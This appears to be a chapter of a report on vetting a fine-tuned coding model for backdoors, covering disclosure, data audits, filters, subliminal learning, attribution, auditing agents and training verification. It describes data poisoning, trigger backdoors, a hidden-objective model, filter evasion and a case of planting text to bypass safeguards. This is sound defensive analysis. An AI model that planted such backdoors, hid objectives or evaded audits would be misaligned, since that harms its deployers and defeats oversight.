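Suppose Osier's model card has four sentences. Osier fine-tuned the laboratory's 8B model on 60,000 "carefully curated" programming sessions. The fine-tuned model scores nine points higher than the base model on a coding benchmark. Companies may use it for free. The last sentence gives an email address for questions.

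Many models come with less documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier study of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a card. Still, the reviewer needs more than four sentences, and she can look for the missing information under seven headings. An AIBOM may contain some of the same entries.

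| What to look for | Route of entry it bears on | What a blank means for her |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and exact version | Poisoned web text or an insider at the laboratory | She can't tell whose pretraining she is inheriting, or choose a reference model with confidence |
| Pretraining data sources and cut-off date | Poisoned web text | She can't exclude any poisoned page published before the model's release |
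| Fine-tuning data | A third party's fine-tune or adapter | She can't check whether a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned went into the model |
| Suppliers of data, labelling and computing | Insiders, and poison in somebody else's dataset | She doesn't know how many people could have changed the model or its data |
| Evaluation conditions | None directly | She can't tell which inputs anyone has tested, or whether they resemble Marlpit's work |
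| Later merges, quantization and edits | A weight edit or a swapped file | The file that Osier tested may differ from the one it uploaded |
| A named, answerable party | All five routes | She has nobody who can confirm a hash, answer questions or accept liability |

Osier's card touches on four of these headings but completes none. It names the base model without a version or hash, so if the laboratory has published two releases under one name, the reviewer could compare against the wrong one. It describes the programming sessions as "carefully curated" but doesn't identify who wrote them. It reports a benchmark score but omits the agent program, the sampling settings and the number of attempts allowed. It also gives an email address, which may belong to anybody.

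She should start with the fine-tuning data and ask Osier which datasets it used, which version of each, which examples it wrote itself, and whether another model generated any of the examples. If Osier answers that half the sessions came from a public collection, she will know that a stranger could have poisoned them and which collection to investigate.

A cut-off date can help her rule out sources of poisoning later. Suppose researchers discover poisoned pages that went online in March. A base model whose pretraining data ended the previous December can't have been trained on them, although Osier might have included the same text when it fine-tuned the model in June. She therefore needs a date for each stage of training.

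An AI agent could help her collect the documents, but she should read the important ones herself. Wan and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude 4 with six companies. For each company, it found relevant information that the researchers had missed on between 8 and 17 indicators. It did much worse on data, computing and the other inputs to training, where it added information on at most one indicator per company and missed what the researchers had found on up to eight. They think this is because the answers are in a few long documents that take careful reading. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so an expert had to check its findings.

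### How much the large developers disclose

The 13 companies in the index scored an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous year's indicators unchanged, made some of the others stricter, and evaluated several companies for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

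Training data is one of the subjects companies disclose least about. They satisfied 31% of the indicators on how they acquired their data and 15% of the indicators on its size, languages, subject areas and availability. Eight of the 13 companies satisfied none of the indicators in the second group.

The table compares six of the models, which were their companies' flagships in May 2025. Each figure is the share of indicators that the company satisfied.

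| Model | Weights | Acquiring the data | Properties of the data | Model design and origins | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta Llama 4 | Open | 33% | 20% | 75% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 17% | 20% | 75% | 20% |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | Open | 17% | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | Closed | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

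Open weights don't guarantee open data. Someone building on Qwen 3 could read about its design and inspect every weight, but would learn little about the text it was trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about the risks they had considered and tested for, but satisfied none of the indicators on data properties. IBM's scores suggest that companies largely choose secrecy, since IBM also sells to businesses and faces the same competitors.

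Because blanks are so common, they aren't much evidence of bad intent. Suppose honest developers leave out the details of their data 85% of the time, roughly the rate in the index, and developers who have planted a backdoor always leave them out. A blank then multiplies the odds of a deliberate backdoor by 1/0.85, or about 1.2. The true factor may be lower, because a dishonest developer could fill in the field with something plausible.

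Even a full score wouldn't show that a company had searched for poisoned data or tested for backdoors, because none of the 100 indicators specifically concerns either. A company could describe such work in its account of risks or data processing, but it could also earn those points by discussing other risks and other kinds of filtering. The security indicators cover theft of the weights, rewards for reporting flaws, and incident reporting. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. Some of the same controls might stop an insider from altering the weights, but a company can satisfy the indicator without discussing that.

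The index scores what companies disclose but doesn't audit whether it is true. Seven of the companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Granite's perfect marks on data make it much easier to investigate than Qwen 3, but they don't establish that its data is clean.

### A model whose makers documented its backdoors

Gaperon, the English-French family of models whose internal activity Lasnier and Antoun studied, is an example of a developer disclosing backdoors it knows about. Godey and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria, planted the two language-switching backdoors so that other researchers could practise on them. They disclose what the payload is, how many triggered passages they used (25,600 for each language), and that the UK's AI Security Institute supplied the passages.

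They also report that, on 1,000 web documents from a more recent collection than the training data, the backdoors made the smallest model switch language about 90% of the time, and the 8B and 24B models at least 98% of the time. Each of the passages had appeared only once among trillions of tokens.

With this information, a company considering Gaperon could test for the triggers, watch for the payload or choose another model. If Godey and colleagues had left out those two pages, the weights, their hashes and their benchmark scores would have been the same, and the rest of the long and unusually open report would have given readers no reason to suspect a backdoor.

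Even this report leaves some things unclear. In the introduction, the researchers write that they included three kinds of harmless poisoning, but the section on poisoning describes only two, the language triggers and a set of 130 invented facts. The third may be something they describe elsewhere, such as the benchmark questions they deliberately added to one version, or the count may be a mistake. They also list hundreds of intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) among the things they are releasing, but they add in a footnote that these will follow in the coming weeks.

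Lasnier and colleagues got the triggers to work in their own experiments, but Antoun is an author of both papers, which weakens this as outside confirmation. The models are public, so a team with no connection to Inria could repeat the test.

The Gaperon disclosure covers only the backdoors that its developers planted. Godey and colleagues warn that any model trained on web text is potentially vulnerable to poisoning, and Gaperon was trained on a great deal of it. They also say that they did no comprehensive safety evaluation, extensive red-teaming (having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) or testing of robustness to attacks. The report therefore doesn't rule out that someone else also poisoned Gaperon.

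### The EU's summary of training content

In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put a model on the EU market. The template has space for links to earlier versions of the summary, so readers can see what a provider has changed.

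The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for it, was to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, after which a provider without a proper summary risks penalties. Models already on the market when the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the form is six pages long and has three parts:

1. General information about the provider, the model and the types of data.
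2. A list of data sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
3. Data processing, meaning how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

The form does not cover poisoning, because its purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Under the Act, a summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) accordingly presents the form as a "common minimal baseline", and providers can add more.

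Blankvoort and colleagues searched for providers' published summaries in January 2026 and found only four, along with a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search took place more than six months before enforcement was due to start, so these companies may have published summaries since.

The researchers scored the five documents on 242 points of clarity, completeness and usefulness. The document for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Its makers filled in every field and marked the ones that didn't apply, so a reader could distinguish "none" from "not stated". Phi-4's document got a D and an F. Its only answer to a question about whether public data went into the model was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws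 and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document to satisfy the Act.

A summary as good as the one for Apertus still wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned pages. Suppose a provider went well beyond what the form requires and listed every source that supplied at least 0.1% of its training tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to backdoor a 13B model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, about 600 times below that threshold. A complete list of websites wouldn't help much either. In the attack that Graf and colleagues simulated, the poison consists of comments on other people's pages, so the list would show only ordinary sites. The provider also wouldn't mention the poisoned pages, because it wouldn't know about them.

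The summary becomes more useful when someone finds the poisoned data independently. If researchers announced that one release of a public dataset contained poisoned pages, Marlpit could check whether the laboratory had listed that dataset. Marlpit might then have to ask which release the laboratory used and whether the laboratory's filters removed the pages.

Osier's own duties under the Act are less clear. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, is a modified version of an earlier model, and Blankvoort and colleagues were uncertain what the law requires when the earlier model has no summary. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration, published a summary for Bielik, which it fine-tuned from a Mistral model, but Blankvoort and colleagues found none from Mistral. A customer could therefore read a careful account of Bielik's Polish legal texts and still know very little about the data used to train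 its base model.

### Holding the supplier to its answers

Marlpit can get more from Osier's disclosures by making them part of a contract. The reviewer first needs Osier's legal name and a person with authority to sign for it. She can then ask Osier to confirm the base model and its hash, list the fine-tuning datasets, state that nobody changed the weights after the final evaluation, and promise to tell Marlpit if it learns that any of this is wrong. Putting these statements in a contract doesn't make them true, but Marlpit may be able to recover its losses if they are false. The contract also gives Osier a reason to check its records before signing.

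The wording matters because Osier may be honest but mistaken. It can truthfully promise that it knows of no backdoor even if a poisoned example came in unnoticed with somebody else's dataset. Promising that the model contains no backdoor would mean taking on a risk it can't measure, and a sensible lawyer would advise against signing. With only five people, Osier could hardly pay for the damage to a water utility's billing system.

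Osier could more realistically promise to keep its training examples, with their sources and dates, and show them to Marlpit or an auditor on request. It can keep that promise without knowing whether its model has a backdoor. Access to the examples would also let somebody look for poisoned ones directly, which no description of the data allows.

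## Auditing the training data

Suppose Osier keeps its promise and gives Marlpit's reviewer the 60,000 programming sessions from its fine-tuning. She can now look for the poisoned examples directly, without first guessing a trigger. The laboratory hasn't released its pretraining data, so she can audit only the fine-tuning stage. An auditor inside the laboratory would follow much the same steps on perhaps a billion documents, but several of them work far better on the smaller collection.

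### Fixing the collection and checking its sources

An audit is worth little if somebody can change the data afterwards, so the reviewer hashes every session and keeps the list of hashes, as she would for the files in a release. The hashes identify the data she examined, but establishing whether Osier trained on exactly those sessions requires evidence about the training run.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, recommends that developers record a stable web address and collection date for each pretraining document, and which model generated each synthetic example. It also recommends logging every filter and edit, so that investigators can later work out where poisoning occurred, and being especially careful with data from outside suppliers.

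Suppose Osier's records show that 30,000 sessions came from a public collection that anyone could contribute to, 20,000 came from another language model, and Osier's staff wrote the rest. The auditor should spend most of her time on the public sessions and ask which model generated the synthetic ones.

Banerjee and Aarne cite one case of poisoning outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it calls for some caution, but the case shows why a developer's assurance that it used only public repositories isn't enough to rule out poisoning.

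### Searching for duplicates and odd associations

A model usually needs several examples to learn a rule, so an attacker often has to repeat something. Matching hashes identify exact copies. To find near copies, a program can split each document into overlapping runs of five words and compute the Jaccard index for each pair of documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Two pages with 200 distinct runs each, 150 of them shared, score 150/250, or 0.6, while unrelated pages score close to zero.

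Most of the duplicates will be harmless, because programmers paste the same licence notice into thousands of files. It is more useful to search for strings that occur together with an unusual response. Suppose one phrase appears in 40 of the 60,000 sessions, and a command that downloads a program from a particular address appears in 50. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of sessions containing both would be about 0.03 (40 × 50 / 60,000). If 38 sessions contain both, the reviewer should read them all. She may find an ordinary installation guide, but checking won't take long.

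This search depends on repeated text. If the trigger is the code's subject matter and the payload is a missing access check, the poisoned sessions may share no phrase and contain no suspicious command.

### What filters caught in a test

A filter checks training examples one by one for signs of poisoning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested four filters on mathematics examples of the kind a company might collect from its users. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. The poison made the fine-tuned model leak other contributors' questions. The poisoned examples looked like honest contributions, so the filters faced a difficulty similar to that posed by a triggered backdoor, although this attack was not one.

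Three of the filters were anomaly detectors that worked on the text of the examples instead of a model's activations. The fourth was a language model that judged each example on criteria such as safety, privacy and relevance to the task. Furukawa and Oprea scored the filters by F1, which for precision *P* (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall *R* (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags) is

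F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best result came from a detector called CVDD, which had an F1 of 0.378 (precision 0.369, recall 0.388) when given only the responses. When given only the questions, it found no poisoned examples. The other two anomaly detectors never scored above 0.04, and the language model scored 0.024.

So the best filter missed about 61% of the poisoned examples, and about 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. Removing everything it flagged would have left roughly 60 poisoned examples. In another experiment on the same dataset, 50 were enough to more than triple the rate at which one of the models leaked questions almost word for word. The anomaly detectors also had an advantage that Marlpit's reviewer wouldn't have, because Furukawa and Oprea knew that about 2% of the examples were poisoned and set the detectors to flag that share.

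A filter's success rate depends on what it has to recognise, so 0.378 does not apply to filters in general. A session in which the assistant downloads a program from an unfamiliar server is much easier to recognise than a well-written mathematics question, but a session that leaves out an access check is probably closer in difficulty to the mathematics question.

### Filtering a billion documents

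Suppose a laboratory has a much better filter, with a recall of 99%, so one poisoned document in 100 gets through. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents in the training set were enough for the attack to work. To get 250 past this filter, an attacker must plant 250 / 0.01 = 25,000. An attacker who plants only 250 gets two or three through and almost certainly fails. The filter helps because it multiplies the number of documents an attacker must plant by 100.

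The filter also flags clean documents by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of a billion, it discards ten million good documents. The laboratory may be able to do without them, but it can't have people check that many. If the filter also caught about 24,750 of 25,000 planted documents, only one in 405 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with five trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They take the 250 documents to be about 287,000 tokens. The figures from Souly and colleagues imply about 420,000, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. With a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the training text. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to matter, and they call data auditing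 "significantly underdeveloped". Their calculation assumes that the filter discards no good text, but they expect realistic filters to discard enough to make the model worse.

This argument is weakest in assuming that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. A payload more useful than gibberish may also need more documents, as Hu and colleagues' experiment suggested. If the attack takes 25,000 documents, the attacker facing the 99% filter has to plant 2.5 million.

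The argument also overestimates filters. A filter's measured recall depends on the poison its makers tested it on, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can write something different. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret. They also suggest canary tests, in which the developer plants known bad samples to check that nobody has sabotaged the filter. If a filter catches all 300 canaries, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence by the 3/*n* rule, but only for poison that resembles the canaries.

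### Reading a random sample

People can notice things that a filter has no rule for, but they read slowly. If *k* documents in a collection are poisoned and an auditor draws a random share *s* of the collection, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is approximately

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of a million has about a 22% chance of containing at least one of them. Reading that sample at one document a minute would take one person about nine working years. Raising the chance to 95% would require a sample of about 12 million, which would take more than a century to read.

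The reader must also recognise a poisoned document when they see it. If they do so with probability *r*, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵏ. With *r* = 0.5, the chance falls from 22% to 12%.

Osier's collection has only 60,000 sessions, so if 250 were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 98.5% chance of containing at least one. At five minutes a session, the reviewer could read the sample in about two weeks. But Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples to make a coding model produce exploitable code. If Osier's collection contained ten, a sample of the same size would have only about a 15% chance of containing at least one.

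### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading and filtering both depend on a poisoned example containing something objectionable. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception called subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard example in *Beyond Owls*. The researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those sequences. The student comes to prefer owls too, although someone reading every line of the data would see only numbers.

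The theory behind this starts from two models with the same initial weights. Let Δ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's output on an input *x* differs from the original model's by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) is a table of how much each part of the output responds to each weight. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

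Δ · *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ = ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no closer, and the student can pick up the trait along the way. If the student starts from different weights, its table *J*(*x*) is different and the argument no longer holds.

Most of the experiments fit this account. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen for preferences about cats, dogs and tigers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and students with the same base model improved at counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher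 had not been trained to count.

Banerjee and Aarne accordingly write that subliminal learning works only between models derived from the same base, but this now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many combinations of small models and counted how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-weight model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. At least in small models, a shared base therefore seems to make transfer much stronger but not to be strictly necessary.

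A backdoor can also pass from teacher to student in this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a 9B teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students built on the same base model and trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the other prompts. The teacher rate on prompts with female names was 95.5%.

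Those students imitated the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. When the researchers used only the text of the sequences, the student needed about 3.4 million of them before the backdoor appeared, and its success rate peaked at 17%. Osier's collection has only 60,000 sessions, which is somewhat reassuring, but a programming session contains far more text than a row of numbers, and Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much this matters in real training.

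*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related kind of poisoning that works across model families and survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

For data like these, knowing who or what produced an example is more useful than reading it. If the model that generated Osier's 20,000 synthetic sessions was built from the same laboratory's base model as Osier's own, the main condition for strong transfer holds, and the reviewer should find out who made the generating model. Text from a trusted person or a well-documented model raises less concern. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that transfer depended mostly on a few tokens, at the rare points where teachers with different traits would have written different text. This may eventually help auditors, but they would need comparable teachers with different traits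 to find those points, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting such an attack in the data.

### Tracing an output back to its source

An auditor who has already seen the payload has an easier task, because she knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne list this targeted search among the most important open problems and consider it more tractable than filtering for every possible poison.

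The best-known tracing tool is *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo models. It finds word-for-word matches between a passage a model has written and the model's full training data, which runs to trillions of tokens. A search takes only a few seconds because the tool uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text. A program can find any phrase by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search, so four trillion positions need only about 42 halvings.

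Exact matching can fail on code whose variables and functions have been renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on such snippets. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the renaming broke the match into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer came first. The tool's mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the true source in the results, was between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below that of another method in the same preliminary test.

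A match also doesn't establish that the document caused the output. The same line of code may occur in thousands of files, and the model may have learned it from any of them. Attribution methods try to measure influence instead. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) discusses several that start from a reported malicious code completion and look for the responsible training files. One of them gives a language model many random subsets of the candidate files, records how probable the malicious completion is with each subset, and fits the equation

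probability ≈ β₀ + β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + …,

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if file *i* is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The files with the largest values of β are the main suspects.

Attribution can be very accurate under favorable conditions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples (5%) with a fixed-string backdoor. Given a prompt that activated the backdoor, its method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly. The poisoned examples shared one trigger and one type of payload, which probably helped.

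All these methods need a bad output to start from. If one ever appears in Marlpit's command log, the reviewer can search the 60,000 sessions for it and for anything similar. A cluster of similar sessions is probably the source. If she finds nothing, the payload may have come from the laboratory's pretraining data or from a weight edit.

### Examining the data and the model together

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested what auditors can do with different kinds of access. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Access to the training data may have helped, but the fourth team also lacked the weights, so we can't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights.

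The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model. Marlpit's reviewer doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and she can't reject every model that makes her suspicious. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied a situation more like hers. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was given a fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning, and rated the risk from 0 to 10. Eight of the fine-tuned models came from published attacks, including one that hid insecure code behind a trigger, and five were harmless. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

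The table shows how often the agent flagged malicious models in its audits, at cutoffs that allowed false alarms in 1% and 5% of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Individual training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
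| Examples, questions and summaries of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Examples, questions and a tailored harmfulness test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and the ability to run Python code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Asking the model questions was almost useless on its own, because the agent didn't know what to ask. The training examples gave it ideas to test. For the backdoor, the agent noticed the trigger in the data, put it into a prompt and saw the model abandon its safety training. Marlpit's reviewer has been unable to take this step with any black-box method. Other copies of a language model read every example and wrote summaries, which helped the agent find an attack in which only 1% of the data was malicious.

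The 4.2% looks odd beside the 59.5% in the same row. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-positive rate of 1% allows only one false alarm. A few harmless models with very high scores can therefore force a much stricter cutoff, which is probably what happened. The headline figure of 56.2% could be just as sensitive to one or two audits. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and the agent detected this.

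Repeating the audit improved detection. A second agent that read ten audits of the same model before giving its own score, using only examples and questions, detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms. A single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%.

The agent detected subliminal learning least often, and when it did flag a case, it often suspected a different attack. Egler and colleagues also expect the agent to miss triggers that depend on meaning, and they warn that attackers could still frequently evade it. They judged attacks by whether the model would answer harmful requests, so their results don't show how well the agent would detect a coding model that leaves out access checks. They assumed the model was harmless before fine-tuning, which Marlpit can't assume about the laboratory's base model. A newer model might be a better auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, but someone would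 have to measure its false alarms again.

Banerjee and Aarne likewise recommend combining data audits with audits of the model. The evidence supports this recommendation, but it comes from a few models in which the researchers had planted the faults themselves.

### What the reviewer can conclude about Osier's data

Suppose the reviewer has checked the sources, searched for repeated strings, read 1,000 random sessions and run an auditing agent several times without finding anything suspicious. She can use the 3/*n* rule to conclude from the random sample, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of the sessions contain poison she would recognise. But 0.3% of 60,000 is 180 sessions, and ten may be enough for a backdoor.

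She can do better than reading at random by using a program to pick out every session in which the assistant downloads something, installs a package, handles a password or changes who may see a record. If there are 3,000 of them, she could read them all in about 250 hours, or share the work with a colleague. If she found no obvious examples of the payloads that worry Marlpit most, she could reasonably say that the collection contains none. She couldn't rule out subtle coding flaws, which an expert can miss, or traits that pass through unrelated text.

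Her conclusion would also cover only the sessions Osier gave her, not the laboratory's pretraining data, later weight edits, or any sessions Osier used but didn't hand over.

A positive finding would be much more informative. If she finds 38 sessions that connect a phrase with a strange command, she can test the phrase as she would a scanner's candidate trigger. If the model doesn't issue the command, the attack may have failed or she may have the wrong phrase. Even then, she should ask Osier to remove the sessions. Osier should then fine-tune again from the laboratory's base model, because further training of the existing weights might suppress the backdoor without removing it.

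## Verifying that the declared training is what happened

The reviewer has audited and hashed the 60,000 sessions that Osier gave her, but a clean audit proves nothing if Osier trained on other data. She now needs evidence that training on those sessions alone produced the file Marlpit downloaded.

### Repeating a step from the transcript

A training run is a long series of steps. In each one, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's loss on them and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The simplest version of a step is

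θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇*L*(θₜ; *d*ₜ).

Here θₜ stands for the weights before the step, *d*ₜ for the batch, and ∇*L* for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the adjustment.

A training transcript contains what somebody needs to repeat these steps: the order of the data, the code, the random seeds, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. If Osier used batches of 16, one pass through its sessions took 3,750 steps. To check step 2,000, the reviewer would do the following:

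1. Load the checkpoint from just before the step, including any running averages that the training program keeps from earlier steps.
2. Fetch the 16 sessions that the transcript lists for the step, and compare their hashes with her own list.
3. Run the declared code on them with the declared settings and random numbers.
4. Compare the resulting weights with Osier's next checkpoint.

If Osier had slipped an extra session into that step, its checkpoint would differ from hers. But Osier must fix the whole transcript before it learns which steps she will check. It can do this by publishing a hash of the transcript, called a commitment, while keeping the contents private for now.

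Storing the checkpoints can be a problem. Each checkpoint of an 8B model takes 16 gigabytes, so 3,750 of them would fill 60 terabytes. If Osier trained only an adapter with 20 million weights, the same number of checkpoints would need about 150 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this kind of re-execution into a formal protocol. Their log records the weights at points during training, the data used between those points, signatures of the data, and other information such as the settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log in compact form:

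distance(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε for every recorded step *i*.

The function *g* repeats the training update on the data *x*ᵢ, and ε is the difference in weights that the verifier tolerates. She needs this tolerance because two honest runs seldom produce identical weights.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) and other studies found that this tolerance lets dishonest trainers produce logs that pass. According to *SciCheck* (2026), making such a log can take fewer resources than training honestly. A log that passes is therefore weaker evidence than the name "proof" suggests.

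Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test that uses memorisation. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. For a training example and a checkpoint, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on the training example.

If the trainer reports the data truthfully, memorisation of the examples from each stretch of training is usually highest at the checkpoint that ends that stretch. If the trainer skipped a large part of the declared data, this peak in memorisation is missing. The verifier can check for it with only the checkpoints and some of the data, without repeating any training.

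Someone planting a backdoor wants to add data, not omit it. If Osier trained on all 60,000 declared sessions and ten undeclared ones, the declared sessions would still show their peaks. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared several methods in *Training Witnesses* and found that this one could not reliably detect additions.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, a protocol for checking a training run while it is in progress. The trainer, perhaps one developer on a team, performs a step and reports the batch, the settings and the new weights. The auditor, perhaps the team's supervisor, repeats the step from the same starting weights and accepts or rejects it before training continues. This suits insider threats, since the auditor can catch a bad step on the day it happens.

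To save work, the auditor freezes the earlier layers and updates only the last one, which turns the model's activations into a score for each possible token. She accepts the step if

‖*W*(auditor) − *W*(trainer)‖₂ < ε,

where *W* is the last layer's table of weights and the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. She sets ε in advance by repeating honest training several times and measuring how far apart the results fall.

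Freezing every layer but the last is sound for a single step, because the last layer's gradient depends on the weights before the step, which freezing doesn't change. The auditor still runs the batch through the whole model but skips most of the gradient calculations. Seddik and colleagues report savings of up to 70% compared with repeating the full step, and checks that were sometimes three times as fast as training. Over several steps, the frozen layers no longer match the trainer's updated ones, and in one test detection got worse as the number of steps rose from one to four.

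The tests covered four models, each with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and two backdoors, one that made a model refuse harmless requests and one that made it answer harmful ones. With 10% of a batch poisoned, the refusal backdoor worked on between 16% and 56% of triggered requests, depending on the model, though results varied considerably between runs. The last-layer check detected poisoning at this level in every model except Llama-3.2-1B, where the distance shifted only once half the batch was poisoned. 10% poisoning had also worked best on that model. Checking a few more layers largely fixed the detection problem.

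The smallest poisoned share that Seddik and colleagues tested was 10%, which is very large for pretraining. One poisoned document of the length that Souly and colleagues used makes up about 0.04% of a batch of 4.7 million tokens, roughly 280 times less. Its effect on the weights in that step would be correspondingly small, and might be impossible to distinguish from the differences between honest runs.

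The method fares better in fine-tuning, where batches are small and one poisoned session in a batch of 16 is already 6% of it. But if Osier trained a LoRA adapter, the auditor would have nothing to compare, because LoRA normally leaves the last layer unchanged. The method also assumes that trainer and auditor use identical hardware.

### Why honest runs disagree

Computers store most numbers in a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

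A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into thousands of parts that it adds at the same time. Different models of GPU split the sum differently, which changes the rounding errors. Training repeats such sums billions of times, and each step carries forward the last one's errors, so two runs that both follow the declared training drift apart. Setting a software library to "deterministic" mode makes a run repeatable on one kind of machine, but *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that another kind may still give a different answer. The random numbers can also differ, because an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different sequence from the same seed.

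An auditor who reruns the training on different hardware has to choose how far her results may differ from the trainer's. A small amount of poison may go undetected if she allows a large difference, but she will accuse honest trainers if she allows too little.

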